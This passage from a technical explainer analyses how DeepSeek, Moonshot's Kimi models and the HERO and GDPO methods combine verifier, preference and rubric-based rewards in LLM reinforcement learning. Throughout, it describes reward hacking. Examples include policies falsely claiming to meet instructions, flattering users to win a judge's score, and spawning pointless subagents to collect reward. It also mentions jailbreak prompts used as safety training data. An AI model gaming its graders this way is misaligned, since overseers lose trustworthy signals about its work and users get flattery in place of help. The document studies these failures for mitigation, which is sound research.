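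DeepSeek's third use of a model as a grader was outside RL. Between the two RL stages, DeepSeek sampled responses from the policy and kept the correct ones as fine-tuning data. When rules couldn't check the responses, V3 judged them against reference answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. The judge's mistakes could still put bad examples into the data, but the policy couldn't learn to exploit those mistakes step by step, as it can with a reward.

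### Why preference rewards came in only for the last 400 steps

R1's second stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400, so the general term in its equation was absent for the first 1,300. DeepSeek says it did this because longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model, which lead the policy to learn to write responses that score highly without matching what people prefer.

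This observation is important, but it doesn't quite establish reward hacking. The helpfulness model wasn't meant to measure contest programming, and training on chat could make a policy worse at programming even if every helpfulness score were correct. To separate the two explanations, DeepSeek would need people, or an independent judge, to rate the chat responses from successive checkpoints. If those ratings fell while the reward rose, the policy would be exploiting the scorer, but if they rose too, the problem would be that the policy was forgetting how to program. DeepSeek reports no such ratings from the run and doesn't describe the high-scoring responses.

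Either explanation supports a short preference phase, and the finished model shows no obvious damage. Over the whole second stage, R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its scores on the other three coding benchmarks in the paper also rose. But DeepSeek published no results from the point where it added the preference rewards, so gains in the first 1,300 steps could hide a decline in the last 400.

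Stopping early limits how far the policy can move towards responses that exploit the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct those errors. In RLHF, a penalty for drifting from a reference model usually helps limit this movement, but R1's penalty was very weak. In the first stage, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never held the policy close to its starting point for long. The second stage kept most of these settings.

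The preference phase also used little data. If the second stage kept the first stage's 32 questions per step, the last 400 steps covered 12,800 prompts, some of them probably reasoning prompts. That total is less than a fifth of the number in the general dataset, so on that assumption most of the general prompts were never used in the run. The large gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard in this stage may have needed fairly little preference training, although Arena-Hard is a lenient test here because the helpfulness model is linked to its format.

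For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated supervised data and ran only hundreds of steps of RL. It lists scaling up RL on such tasks as an open problem among R1's limitations.

### V3.2 replaces preference scores with rubrics

With V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek gave up the short preference phase at the end. The model's single mixed RL stage ran for thousands of steps, a design meant partly to avoid the forgetting that successive stages can cause. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists the parts of the reward but doesn't give a formula for combining them. In the notation used for R1, they would look roughly like this:

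$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{outcome}} - P_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{language}} & \text{if } x \text{ is a reasoning or agent prompt} \\ R_{\text{judge}}(x, y, \text{rubric for } x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a general prompt} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ comes from rules, $P_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty for long responses, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is the score from a generative reward model. The weights are unknown.

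The rule-based branch covers much more in V3.2 than it did in R1. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because checking each attempt took too long. For V3.2, it generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for agent tasks, in which the policy uses tools over several steps. The length penalty is also new. R1 sometimes reasoned too long about simple questions, and its reward had no term to discourage this.

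On general prompts, the rubric-based judge replaced R1's helpfulness and safety models. This could remove the need to choose between the two datasets, because the rubric for the painkiller question can include one criterion for usefulness and another for safety. DeepSeek doesn't say whether its rubrics combine criteria this way. R1 added the language reward on all prompts, but DeepSeek mentions it for V3.2 only on reasoning and agent prompts.

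In V3.2, DeepSeek also stopped dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which changed how strongly an added term can affect the update. In the earlier group of 16 correct responses, the twelve in one language would now get about +0.01 and the four with stray words about −0.04. In a group with twelve right answers and four wrong ones, the right answers would get +0.25 and the wrong ones −0.75. A small difference in the language reward therefore leads to a small update, even when the responses tie on everything else.

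DeepSeek found a second way to keep the language consistent, without using the reward. A developer who can prevent a fault this way has one fewer reward term to balance. The method starts with top-p sampling, which excludes very improbable words when the policy writes a response. DeepSeek recorded which words were excluded at each position and applied the same exclusions when it calculated the update. It reports that this combination preserved language consistency during RL.

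The best strength for the penalty on drifting from the reference model also varied by domain. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could give better results. When a pipeline sets this penalty by domain, the prompt's type determines both which reward applies and how freely the policy may change in response to a score.

Rubrics may have partly solved the problem behind the 400-step limit, since V3.2 trained for thousands of steps with a judge model in the mixture. But the runs also differ in that V3.2 kept training on checkable problems alongside the general ones, which would help to maintain its programming ability even if the policy were exploiting the judge. If the fall on Codeforces was mainly forgetting, the mixture could have prevented it without any improvement in the reward. DeepSeek doesn't report a comparison that would settle this, such as the same mixed run with R1's preference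 model.

DeepSeek removed the general branch in an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, which it trained only on reasoning data. It also reduced the length penalty and added a dataset and reward method for mathematical proofs from its earlier DeepSeekMath-V2 project. DeepSeek had excluded proofs from R1's training because it lacked a reliable way to check them, but by the time of V3.2-Speciale they had become usable RL data.

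### V4 keeps the rewards and drops the mixed run

In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced the mixed RL stage with distillation from specialists, but it kept most of the reward design for training those specialists. Rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are harder to verify, DeepSeek again uses rubrics and a generative reward model, and it explicitly says it no longer uses conventional preference models.

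DeepSeek now uses the length penalty to help distinguish V4's modes. V4 has one mode without visible reasoning and two with it, High and Max, and DeepSeek trained specialists for each mode with its own length penalty and context window. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, V4-Pro scored 34.5 in High mode and 37.7 in Max mode. The gain can't be attributed to Max mode's weaker length penalty alone, because Max mode also allows a longer context and adds an instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible.

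The largest change to the reward is that the policy acts as its own generative reward model. DeepSeek uses RL to train the policy's judging together with its answering. This resembles V3, which also judged its own open-ended answers, but DeepSeek now trains the judging directly. DeepSeek claims that the model's reasoning makes the scores highly robust and that it needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. It gives no measurements for these claims and doesn't explain how it rewards judgements. It may reward correct verdicts, as in the training of DeepSeek-GRM.

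The final merging step has an equation that raises the same question as R1's:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist, $w_i$ is that specialist's weight, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the final model's word probabilities are from the specialist's. The final model writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at each position towards the specialist's. No grader scores the response at this stage, so the rewards affect the final model only through the specialists they were used to train.

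DeepSeek says the final model learns selectively from the specialist relevant to the task, so it follows the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code. Taken literally, though, the sum would pull the answer to a mathematics problem towards more than ten specialists at once, including any trained for unrelated work. DeepSeek's software also suggests that each training sample has one specialist assigned to it, because it sorts the samples by specialist in order to load each specialist's output layer only once per small batch. If so, this sum is also mostly routing, and DeepSeek has to choose a specialist to guide the refund letter instead of a grader to score it.

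There are only hints about what changed in V4's successor. DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and credited new pre-training methods and larger-scale RL for results ahead of V4-Pro's. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, an October update used RL "based on self-feedback" to improve the model's ability to build complete software projects. ABC Color's *DeepSeek mejora su IA para programación y abre un buscador propio* (2026) instead lists reinforcement learning and self-feedback separately, so it is unclear whether the feedback was the reward. Self-feedback could mean that the policy scores its own work against a rubric, as in V4, or that it runs the program it has written and corrects the errors.

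## A policy that judges itself: Kimi K2

DeepSeek trained V4 to judge as well as to answer, but published little about how. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had already described a version of the same idea in more detail in *Kimi K2* (2025). The report covers a model with about a trillion parameters that answers without extended reasoning. One half of Kimi K2's RL stage is a "gym" of tasks with checkable outcomes. In the other half, which covers creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares pairs of its own responses. The Kimi team keeps training the model as a judge on results from the gym, and argues that this also improves its judgments on tasks that no program can check.

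### The gym of verifiable tasks

| Tasks | Prompts | What checks the response |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and logic puzzles | Expert annotations, extracted question-answer pairs, open datasets | Known answers or puzzle rules (inferred) |
| Competition programming | Open-source and synthetic problems | Tests, including human-written ones found in the pre-training data |
| Software engineering | GitHub issues and pull requests | Unit tests run in a sandbox |
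| Complex instructions | Written by experts, by automated augmentation and by a specially trained model | Code, a judge model and a check for false claims |
| Faithfulness | Settings such as tool use over several turns | A judge model that assesses each sentence |
| Safety | Human-written prompts that another model develops into jailbreak attempts | A judge model with a rubric for the task |

Despite the gym's name, its rewards for instruction following, faithfulness and safety depend partly or wholly on judge models. Judges are prone to false positives, so these rewards can contain them too, which matters because the team later uses the gym to correct another judge.

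For mathematics, science and logic, the team kept only problems of moderate difficulty. It measured difficulty by the fine-tuned model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. This excluded many problems on which every response in a group would get the same reward.

Instruction following gets the most elaborate checking. A program checks constraints such as length, and a judge model checks those that need interpretation. The policy could exploit the judge by ending a reply with "This meets all five of your conditions" when it meets only three, because a judge that doesn't check carefully may accept the claim. The team therefore added a "hack-check" layer that looks specifically for false claims of compliance. It also fine-tuned a model to write new instructions that test for particular failure modes.

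The faithfulness judge looks for sentences that make a factual claim without supporting evidence in the context. If the prompt included the company's policy, the judge should flag the 30-day limit that reply E to the refund request invented while citing article 7.2, however polished the rest of the letter was. Without the company's policy in the prompt, even a true account of the clause would be unsupported. A model could also satisfy the judge by making very few factual claims, so training also needs rewards that penalise empty answers.

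Kimi K2 does well on tests of this ability. On FACTS Grounding, it scored 88.5, compared with 86.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.3 for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. That benchmark inspired the judge, so it is a lenient test of a model trained on this reward. On FaithJudge, which uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader, Kimi K2 scored 92.6, slightly behind Gemini's 93.2 and well ahead of DeepSeek-V3's 83.4. The ability therefore seems real, but we can't tell from comparing different companies' models how much of it came from this reward.

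### The self-critique loop

The Kimi team calls the model an *actor* when it answers and a *critic* when it judges. (In PPO, "critic" usually means the value model, but Kimi K2's critic is a language-model judge.) The loop works as follows:

1. During supervised fine-tuning, the team trains K2 on open-source and in-house preference data, so that it starts RL as a competent judge.
2. The actor writes several responses to a general prompt.
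3. The critic compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. The ranking supplies the reward for the policy update, through a conversion that the team doesn't specify.
5. Meanwhile, the team keeps updating the critic on the policy's latest responses to prompts from the gym.

The team refers to "the critic model" but also to a model that evaluates its own outputs. The actor and critic could share one set of weights or be two copies that start out the same. If they share weights, every update to the actor also changes the critic.

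The critic works with three kinds of rubric. *Core* rubrics express the general values that the team wants in its assistant, *prescriptive* rubrics aim to prevent reward hacking, and the company's data team writes further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. An appendix prints the core and prescriptive ones:

| Rubric | Kind | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | Core | A succinct response that fully addresses the request, avoids long lists unless needed, and gives one definite answer when the user expects a choice |
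| Conversational fluency and engagement | Core | A natural dialogue with relevant observations, sparing use of follow-up questions and a suitable tone |
| Objective and grounded interaction | Core | No comments on the query itself or on the interaction, and no flattery |
| Initial praise | Prescriptive | No opening compliment to the user or the question |
| Explicit justification | Prescriptive | No sentence explaining why the response is good or how it met the request |

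The two prescriptive rules ban sentences that do more to raise the score than to help the user. A sentence about how well the response meets the request is an argument for a high score, much like the false claims of compliance that the gym's hack-check layer checks for.

None of the five rubrics measures whether the response is true. The word "grounded" in the third core rubric refers to tone and focus. Yet the team lists factuality, depth of reasoning and safety among the goals of this reward. The data team's rubrics may cover these goals for some prompts. Otherwise, these goals depend on the critic's judgement. The critic has considerable discretion because the team makes only certain rubrics mandatory and lets it weigh the others against its "internal priors".

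The Kimi team acknowledges that these rubrics may favour confident responses even when a question is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks which of two pension plans is better without giving their age. A reply that simply picks one may beat a reply that explains how the choice depends on age, because picking one fits the clarity rubric. The team also says its prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong", but neither of the two printed rules does so. The critic may have further rules, or it may apply the ban on self-justification to self-doubt as well. The team expects the model to overstate its certainty at times and suggests that later rubrics should treat uncertainty more carefully.

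### Does checking answers make a better judge of writing?

The case for updating the critic on the gym's results is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

- Training on verified responses makes the critic better at judging responses of that kind.
- The improvement carries over to subjective judgements.
- Rewards for subjective tasks therefore stay grounded in objective results as the policy changes.

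The premise about verified responses is plausible. The Kimi team describes the update only in general terms, but it probably trains the critic to prefer a correct response to a problem over an incorrect one. DeepSeek-GRM and J1 also learned partly from responses with known correctness, and both became better judges overall. Kimi K2's critic has the added advantage of training on responses from the current policy, whereas a judge trained once on a fixed dataset can become outdated as the policy's responses change.

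However, the supply of useful examples shrinks as the policy improves. In a group of 16 responses with eight correct, 64 of the 120 possible pairs contain one right and one wrong response. With 15 correct, only 15 pairs do, and with 16 correct, none do. Choosing moderately difficult problems therefore helps the critic as well as the policy, but the team would need to keep adding harder problems to maintain the effect.

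The main uncertainty is whether the improvement carries over. The Kimi team calls this transfer learning and credits the loop with broad gains, including in creative writing. The team reports benchmark results for the finished model, but alongside this claim it gives no accuracy figures for the critic and no comparison with a critic frozen at the start of RL.

Kimi K2 performs well on open-ended tasks. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, it had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. A model judged that benchmark, but human votes partly support the result. On 17 July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 votes. These results are evidence that the whole recipe works, but the fine-tuning data, the rubrics or a fixed critic could have produced much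 of the gain without any transfer from verified answers.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), on the next model in the series, provides better evidence of transfer. The model was trained on visual tasks with checkable outcomes, such as counting objects and reading charts, and then tested on text alone. Scores rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, which tests the use of long documents. Training with verified rewards can therefore help on tasks outside the training set. But the text benchmarks also have checkable answers, and the paper suggests that the improvement came from questions that resemble the visual tasks. The experiment also did not test how well the model judges other answers.

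Other results suggest that transfer to subjective tasks is weaker. Reasoning RL improved R1's mathematics far more than its open-ended chat. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentary on the K2 report, points out that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about the same as non-reasoning models in English literature and language. (The commentary is not very reliable on training methods, since it claims that DeepSeek used no model-based evaluation in R1's post-training.) Both results are about policies, though, and a model could get better at judging essays without getting better at writing them.

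Liu and colleagues tested judges directly, and their preference model was fairly good at comparing programs but no better than chance at comparing responses for harmlessness. A model can therefore have one skill without the other. But their model didn't go through Kimi K2's kind of update, so we can't conclude that training one skill fails to improve the other.

Practice at finding errors in solutions probably helps the critic more on some criteria than on others. It should help the critic notice that an essay contradicts itself or that a summary misstates its source. It's much less clear why it would help with tone, and the published core rubrics are mostly about tone and manner. A fairly small test would measure the critic's accuracy on held-out human preference pairs before and after the updates, separately for each kind of prompt. A larger one would compare two full runs, one with a frozen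 critic and one with an updated critic, and have people rate the responses.

Even if both premises hold on average, they don't establish the conclusion. Training will push the policy toward whatever errors remain in the critic, and verified examples can only correct errors that affect them. For example, the critic might give slightly higher scores to responses that open with a compliment. Solutions to Sudoku puzzles seldom do, so the update would rarely expose this bias, and the policy could exploit it in conversation. The handwritten rule against initial praise blocks this exploit. The team presumably had seen or expected hacks that updating the critic would not fix.

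Transfer could make some errors worse. In mathematics, responses that express doubt are probably wrong more often than responses that don't, so a critic could learn from verified examples to prefer confidence. If the critic applied that preference to the pension question, it would reinforce the overconfidence that the team attributes to its rubrics.

### Keeping a mixed run stable

The two halves of the reward feed one policy update. For each prompt $x$, the policy writes $K$ responses, and training minimises

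$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $r_i-\bar r$ is the advantage, which Kimi K2 does not divide by the standard deviation, and the logarithm measures how much the probability of response $y_i$ has changed since the policy generated it. The squared term is zero when the logarithm equals $(r_i-\bar r)/\tau$, so each reward sets a target for the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If $\tau$ were 0.5 (an invented value), the target would be $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, for a response scoring 0.25 above its group's mean and about 0.61 for one scoring 0.25 below it. A larger $\tau$ brings both targets closer to 1.

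The formula treats the critic's verdicts and unit test results the same way. The Kimi team found it hard to improve the model consistently across so many domains, so it added three measures to help.

The first is a *budget penalty*. Each type of task has a maximum number of tokens, and the training code cuts off and penalises any response that exceeds it. The team added the limit because RL tends to lengthen responses, and outside reasoning tasks the extra length often isn't worth the expense. The limit should also restrict how far the policy can exploit the critic, since a language-model judge may favour long answers.

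The team counters forgetting with an *auxiliary loss*, which it calls a PTX loss. During RL, this loss keeps training the policy to reproduce good, hand-selected responses. It doesn't depend on any grader, so it continues to pull the policy towards good writing even if the critic starts rewarding something else. The team also says it reduces overfitting to the tasks in the RL run.

The last measure is *temperature decay*. Temperature controls how much randomness the policy uses when it samples a response. The team starts with a high temperature so that the responses in a group differ and the policy can discover unusual approaches to a story or a proof. They lower it later because too much randomness makes the output unreliable. As the responses become more alike, the critic that ranks them will base more of its verdicts on trivial features or chance.

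All three measures are sensible responses to known problems, but the team gives no figures for how much each one contributed. It says that the budget made the model considerably more token-efficient and that the auxiliary loss substantially improved generalisation.

### Rewards in Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, accepts images and video and can divide work among several agents. Its training keeps rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and scores general tasks with generative reward models based on the company's own values. These models assess helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, instruction following and the visual quality of anything the policy creates. The team uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, which makes it harder for the policy to hack the reward by adapting to a single standard.

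The larger change is that Kimi K2.5's judges work "on top of verified reward signals" in settings that include coding and search. In Kimi K2, a subjective reward stayed grounded only if the critic's skill transferred from one kind of prompt to another. In Kimi K2.5, a web page could get one score for working correctly and another for its appearance, so the verified score constrains the same response directly, without transfer. Poems and letters of condolence lack this protection because they have no verified score.

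Visual tasks add verifiers that give partial credit. When the policy outlines an object, a program scores the outline by dividing the area it shares with the correct outline by the total area the two cover. For counting tasks, the reward depends on how far the answer is from the true number. For synthetic visual puzzles, the team used the older Kimi K2 as the judge, so the policy didn't grade itself.

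The Kimi team also revised the token budget because they found that models trained under a rigid limit couldn't make good use of extra tokens when later given them. The new method, *Toggle*, alternates between two phases every $m$ iterations. In one phase, the policy can use the full token limit. In the other, a response gets no reward if it exceeds the budget for its problem and the policy's average accuracy on that problem has reached a threshold $\lambda$. Each problem's budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct responses, measured once at the start of training.

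Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the budget for a problem is 2,000 tokens. If 12 of 16 responses are correct, the average is 0.75, and any correct response longer than 2,000 tokens gets a reward of 0. If only 10 are correct, the average is 0.625, and all 10 keep their reward whatever their length. The policy therefore learns to be brief on problems it can already solve. In tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened responses on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, so the brevity transferred well to other tasks.

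Training the policy to coordinate other agents required a reward with three terms:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The term $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success on the whole task. With this term alone, the policy can end up doing everything with a single agent, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents. The policy could then earn reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. The team gradually reduces the weights on $r_{\text{parallel}}$ and $r_{\text{finish}}$ to zero during training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$. The extra terms help the policy discover parallel work early on, and once they are gone, it gains nothing from creating pointless subagents.

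### Specialists in Kimi K3

*Kimi K3* (July 2026) describes RL across general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, give the order of training as supervised fine-tuning, then RL for nine specialist models, then distillation of all nine into one model. The nine specialists come from training in three domains at three levels of effort, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

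This arrangement resembles DeepSeek-V4's and changes which models a judge's mistakes can damage directly. In Kimi K2, rewards from the critic and the unit tests were used to update the same policy in the same run. In K3, an error in judging conversation would first affect the general specialists, and would reach the final model only if distillation carried over the resulting habits.

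## Putting binary and continuous scores on one scale

A verifier returns 0 or 1, while a preference model's scale is arbitrary, so there is no fixed conversion between their scores. When both score the same responses, the formula for combining the scores can determine which response the policy learns to imitate.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a mathematics problem and only the first is right. The verifier scores the responses (1, 0, 0, 0). The preference model scores them (2, 6, 4, 4), because the right answer is terse and the second response is polished. Adding the raw scores gives (3, 6, 4, 4), with a mean of 4.25 and a standard deviation of 1.09. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.15, +1.61, −0.23 and −0.23, so training makes the only right answer less probable and a wrong one more probable.

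Standardising each signal before adding them only partly fixes the problem. Subtracting each signal's group mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns the verifier scores into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and the preference scores into (−1.41, 1.41, 0, 0). The sums are (0.32, 0.84, −0.58, −0.58). The correct first answer now gets a positive advantage, but the incorrect second answer still gets a larger one.

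Standardising equalises the two signals' spreads, which doesn't make the verifier's verdict final. If a share $q$ of the responses is right, the standardised verifier scores of right and wrong answers differ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The gap between the standardized verifier scores of right and wrong answers is 2.31 when one answer in four is right, and reaches its minimum of 2 when half are. A wrong answer gets the higher combined score whenever the preference model scores it above a right one by more than this gap, measured in the preference model's own standard deviations. Here the preference model scores the second response 2.83 standard deviations above the first. In a group of 16 with normally distributed scores, the highest and lowest are about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, so a reversal is often possible. A larger weight on the verifier would fix this group, but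 the same weight may not work for another.

### HERO: ranking within the verifier's verdicts

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, avoid the reversal by letting the preference model rank responses only against others with the same verdict. Their method, developed at Meta and called HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), first splits the group into responses that the verifier accepted and responses that it rejected. It then rescales the preference scores $s$ separately in each set:

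$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the verifier rejected the response} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the verifier accepted it} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest preference scores in the same set, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rejected responses score between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. If $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1, every accepted response scores higher than every rejected one.

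With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, the setting for problems that are easy to verify, the rewards for the example group become (0.95, 0.05, −0.05, −0.05). The first response is alone in its set, so the fraction is zero and it gets 0.95. The second is the best of the rejected responses, so it gets 0.05. The table gives the advantages after standard GRPO normalisation, except in the row for separate standardisation, which gives the plain sum.

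| Reward | First response (right) | Second response | Third and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Preference model alone | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Raw sum | −1.15 | +1.61 | −0.23 |
| Each standardised, then added | +0.32 | +0.84 | −0.58 |
| HERO | +1.72 | −0.42 | −0.65 |

HERO's result is close to the verifier's, with a small adjustment for quality among the wrong answers. This limits how far it can correct the verifier's mistakes. If the second response were right but the verifier had rejected it for its format, HERO would raise that response's advantage from −0.58 to −0.42, but the policy would still learn to avoid it.

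The rescaling also discards the size of the gaps between preference scores. If two rejected responses were the only ones in their set, they would get −0.05 and 0.05 whether their scores were 4.00 and 4.01 or 4 and 6.

### HERO's weighting by variance

HERO then multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight that depends on how much the preference scores in the group vary. If $\sigma_u$ is their standard deviation and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average over training, the weight is

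$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max}-w_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\sigma_u-\bar\sigma)}}$$

The paper's main text sets $w_{\min}=0.5$, $w_{\max}=2$ and $k=5$, while the appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. In the worked group, $\sigma_u$ is 1.41. If the running average were 1, the main text's settings would give this prompt a weight of 1.83, and a prompt with a $\sigma_u$ of 0.5 would get 0.61.

Tao and colleagues treat a wide spread as a sign that the prompt is difficult and informative. It could also mean that the preference model is unreliable on that prompt, in which case the weight would amplify its errors. Standard GRPO would also cancel the weight exactly, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, and multiplying every reward in a group by 1.83 multiplies the standard deviation by 1.83 too. The paper calls this step advantage reweighting, but its formula applies the weight to rewards. Applying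 it to the normalized advantages instead would avoid the cancellation.

### What HERO gained

Tao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, then trained it on sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. One set had answers that a rule-based checker could confirm. The other contained problems on which generated solutions had failed the check, so it probably includes some that were hard to solve rather than hard to verify. They compared HERO with its two components, the rule-based checker and the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM. The easy-to-verify score averages results on four benchmarks, and the hard-to-verify score averages results on two where GPT-4o compared answers with a reference.

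| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Preference model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to verify | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Preference model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
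| Mixed | Preference model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Mixed | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO has the best average in all six comparisons with Qwen and in all six with a second model, OctoThinker-8B. Its largest lead on the hard-to-verify tests is 9.2 points with Qwen and 3.7 with OctoThinker. The preference-model baseline's scores on all four easy-to-verify benchmarks are identical for the hard and mixed training sets, which suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.

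The preference-only baseline was also unstable. In a separate plot of training on hard-to-verify problems, its average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20%. The MATH500 score of 79.6 in the main results for this kind of training presumably comes from an earlier checkpoint or another run.

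The comparison with naive mixing bears most directly on the worked group. Tao and colleagues combined the raw verifier and preference rewards with a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on the verifier:

| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, verifier weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Mixed, verifier weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Mixed, verifier weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without variance weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
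| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

HERO's 73.2 is its score on one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, and its average over both hard-to-verify benchmarks is 66.3. If the mixed rewards' scores are also from HardVerify-Math, the best one (61.4) beat the verifier alone (61.0) by only 0.4 points, or one problem in 250. In that case, naively adding preference scores barely helped, so HERO's gain came from how it combined the signals. If the mixed rewards' scores are instead averages over both benchmarks, HERO's lead over the best one shrinks from 11.8 points to 4.9.

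The rescaling accounts for most of the gain over the verifier, contributing 2.5 of 3.7 points on the easy tests and 8.4 of 12.2 on HardVerify-Math. The variance weighting adds the other 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math, but these could be noise because they amount to nine or ten of its 250 problems, with one sampled answer each. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference, with scores of 62.8 on the easy tests and 71.4 on HardVerify-Math.

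These experiments all concern mathematics, where a reward model can learn from answers of known correctness. In the rollouts from one training step, AceMath usually scored answers the verifier accepted above those it rejected. In the median group, it had a 92% chance of doing so for a random pair of accepted and rejected answers, though in 13.7% of groups it did little better or worse than chance. A preference model for chat may order wrong answers less sensibly.

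### What a single sum loses

HERO requires one signal that can override the other. A tool-use task might instead reward both a correct call and a correct format, where neither clearly takes priority. The usual method is to add such rewards and normalise the total.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this loses information. (The lead author is not the Liu of the DeepSeek-GRM paper.) Suppose there are two binary rewards and two responses. In one group the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, for totals of (0, 1). In another the second earns both, for totals of (0, 2). Under the convention used in the worked group, standard GRPO gives advantages of (−1, +1) in both cases. Satisfying two requirements counts no more than satisfying one. (The paper divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, so its figures are ±0.71.)

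The shared denominator has a second effect, because it depends on whether the signals agree. For two scores, $v$ and $s$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(v+s) = \operatorname{Var}(v) + \operatorname{Var}(s) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(v,s)$$

In the worked group, the variance is 0.19 + 2.00 − 1.00 = 1.19. If the two signals had been unrelated, the covariance would have been zero, the variance 2.19 and the standard deviation 1.48 instead of 1.09. The graders' disagreement therefore makes GRPO's update 36% larger. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that, in extreme cases, opposing rewards can shrink the standard deviation towards zero and turn noise into large advantages.

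### GDPO: normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). For each prompt, the training code does the following:

1. It standardises each reward $k$ across the group: $A_k^{(j)} = (r_k^{(j)}-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$ for response $j$.
2. It adds the results, with weights if the developer wants them: $S^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$.
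3. It standardises these sums across the whole batch of prompts: $\hat A^{(j)} = (S^{(j)}-\mu_{\text{batch}})/(\sigma_{\text{batch}}+\epsilon)$.

Before the batch step, the second response in the two-response example now gets +1 for earning one reward and +2 for earning both. The batch step stops the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards. Without it, using four unrelated standardised rewards instead of one would double the size of the updates, because their sum has twice the spread. Some of the researchers' runs failed to converge without this step.

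*MO-GRPO* (2025) proposed something similar a few months earlier. It reports that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most, and reweights each reward by its variance to prevent this.

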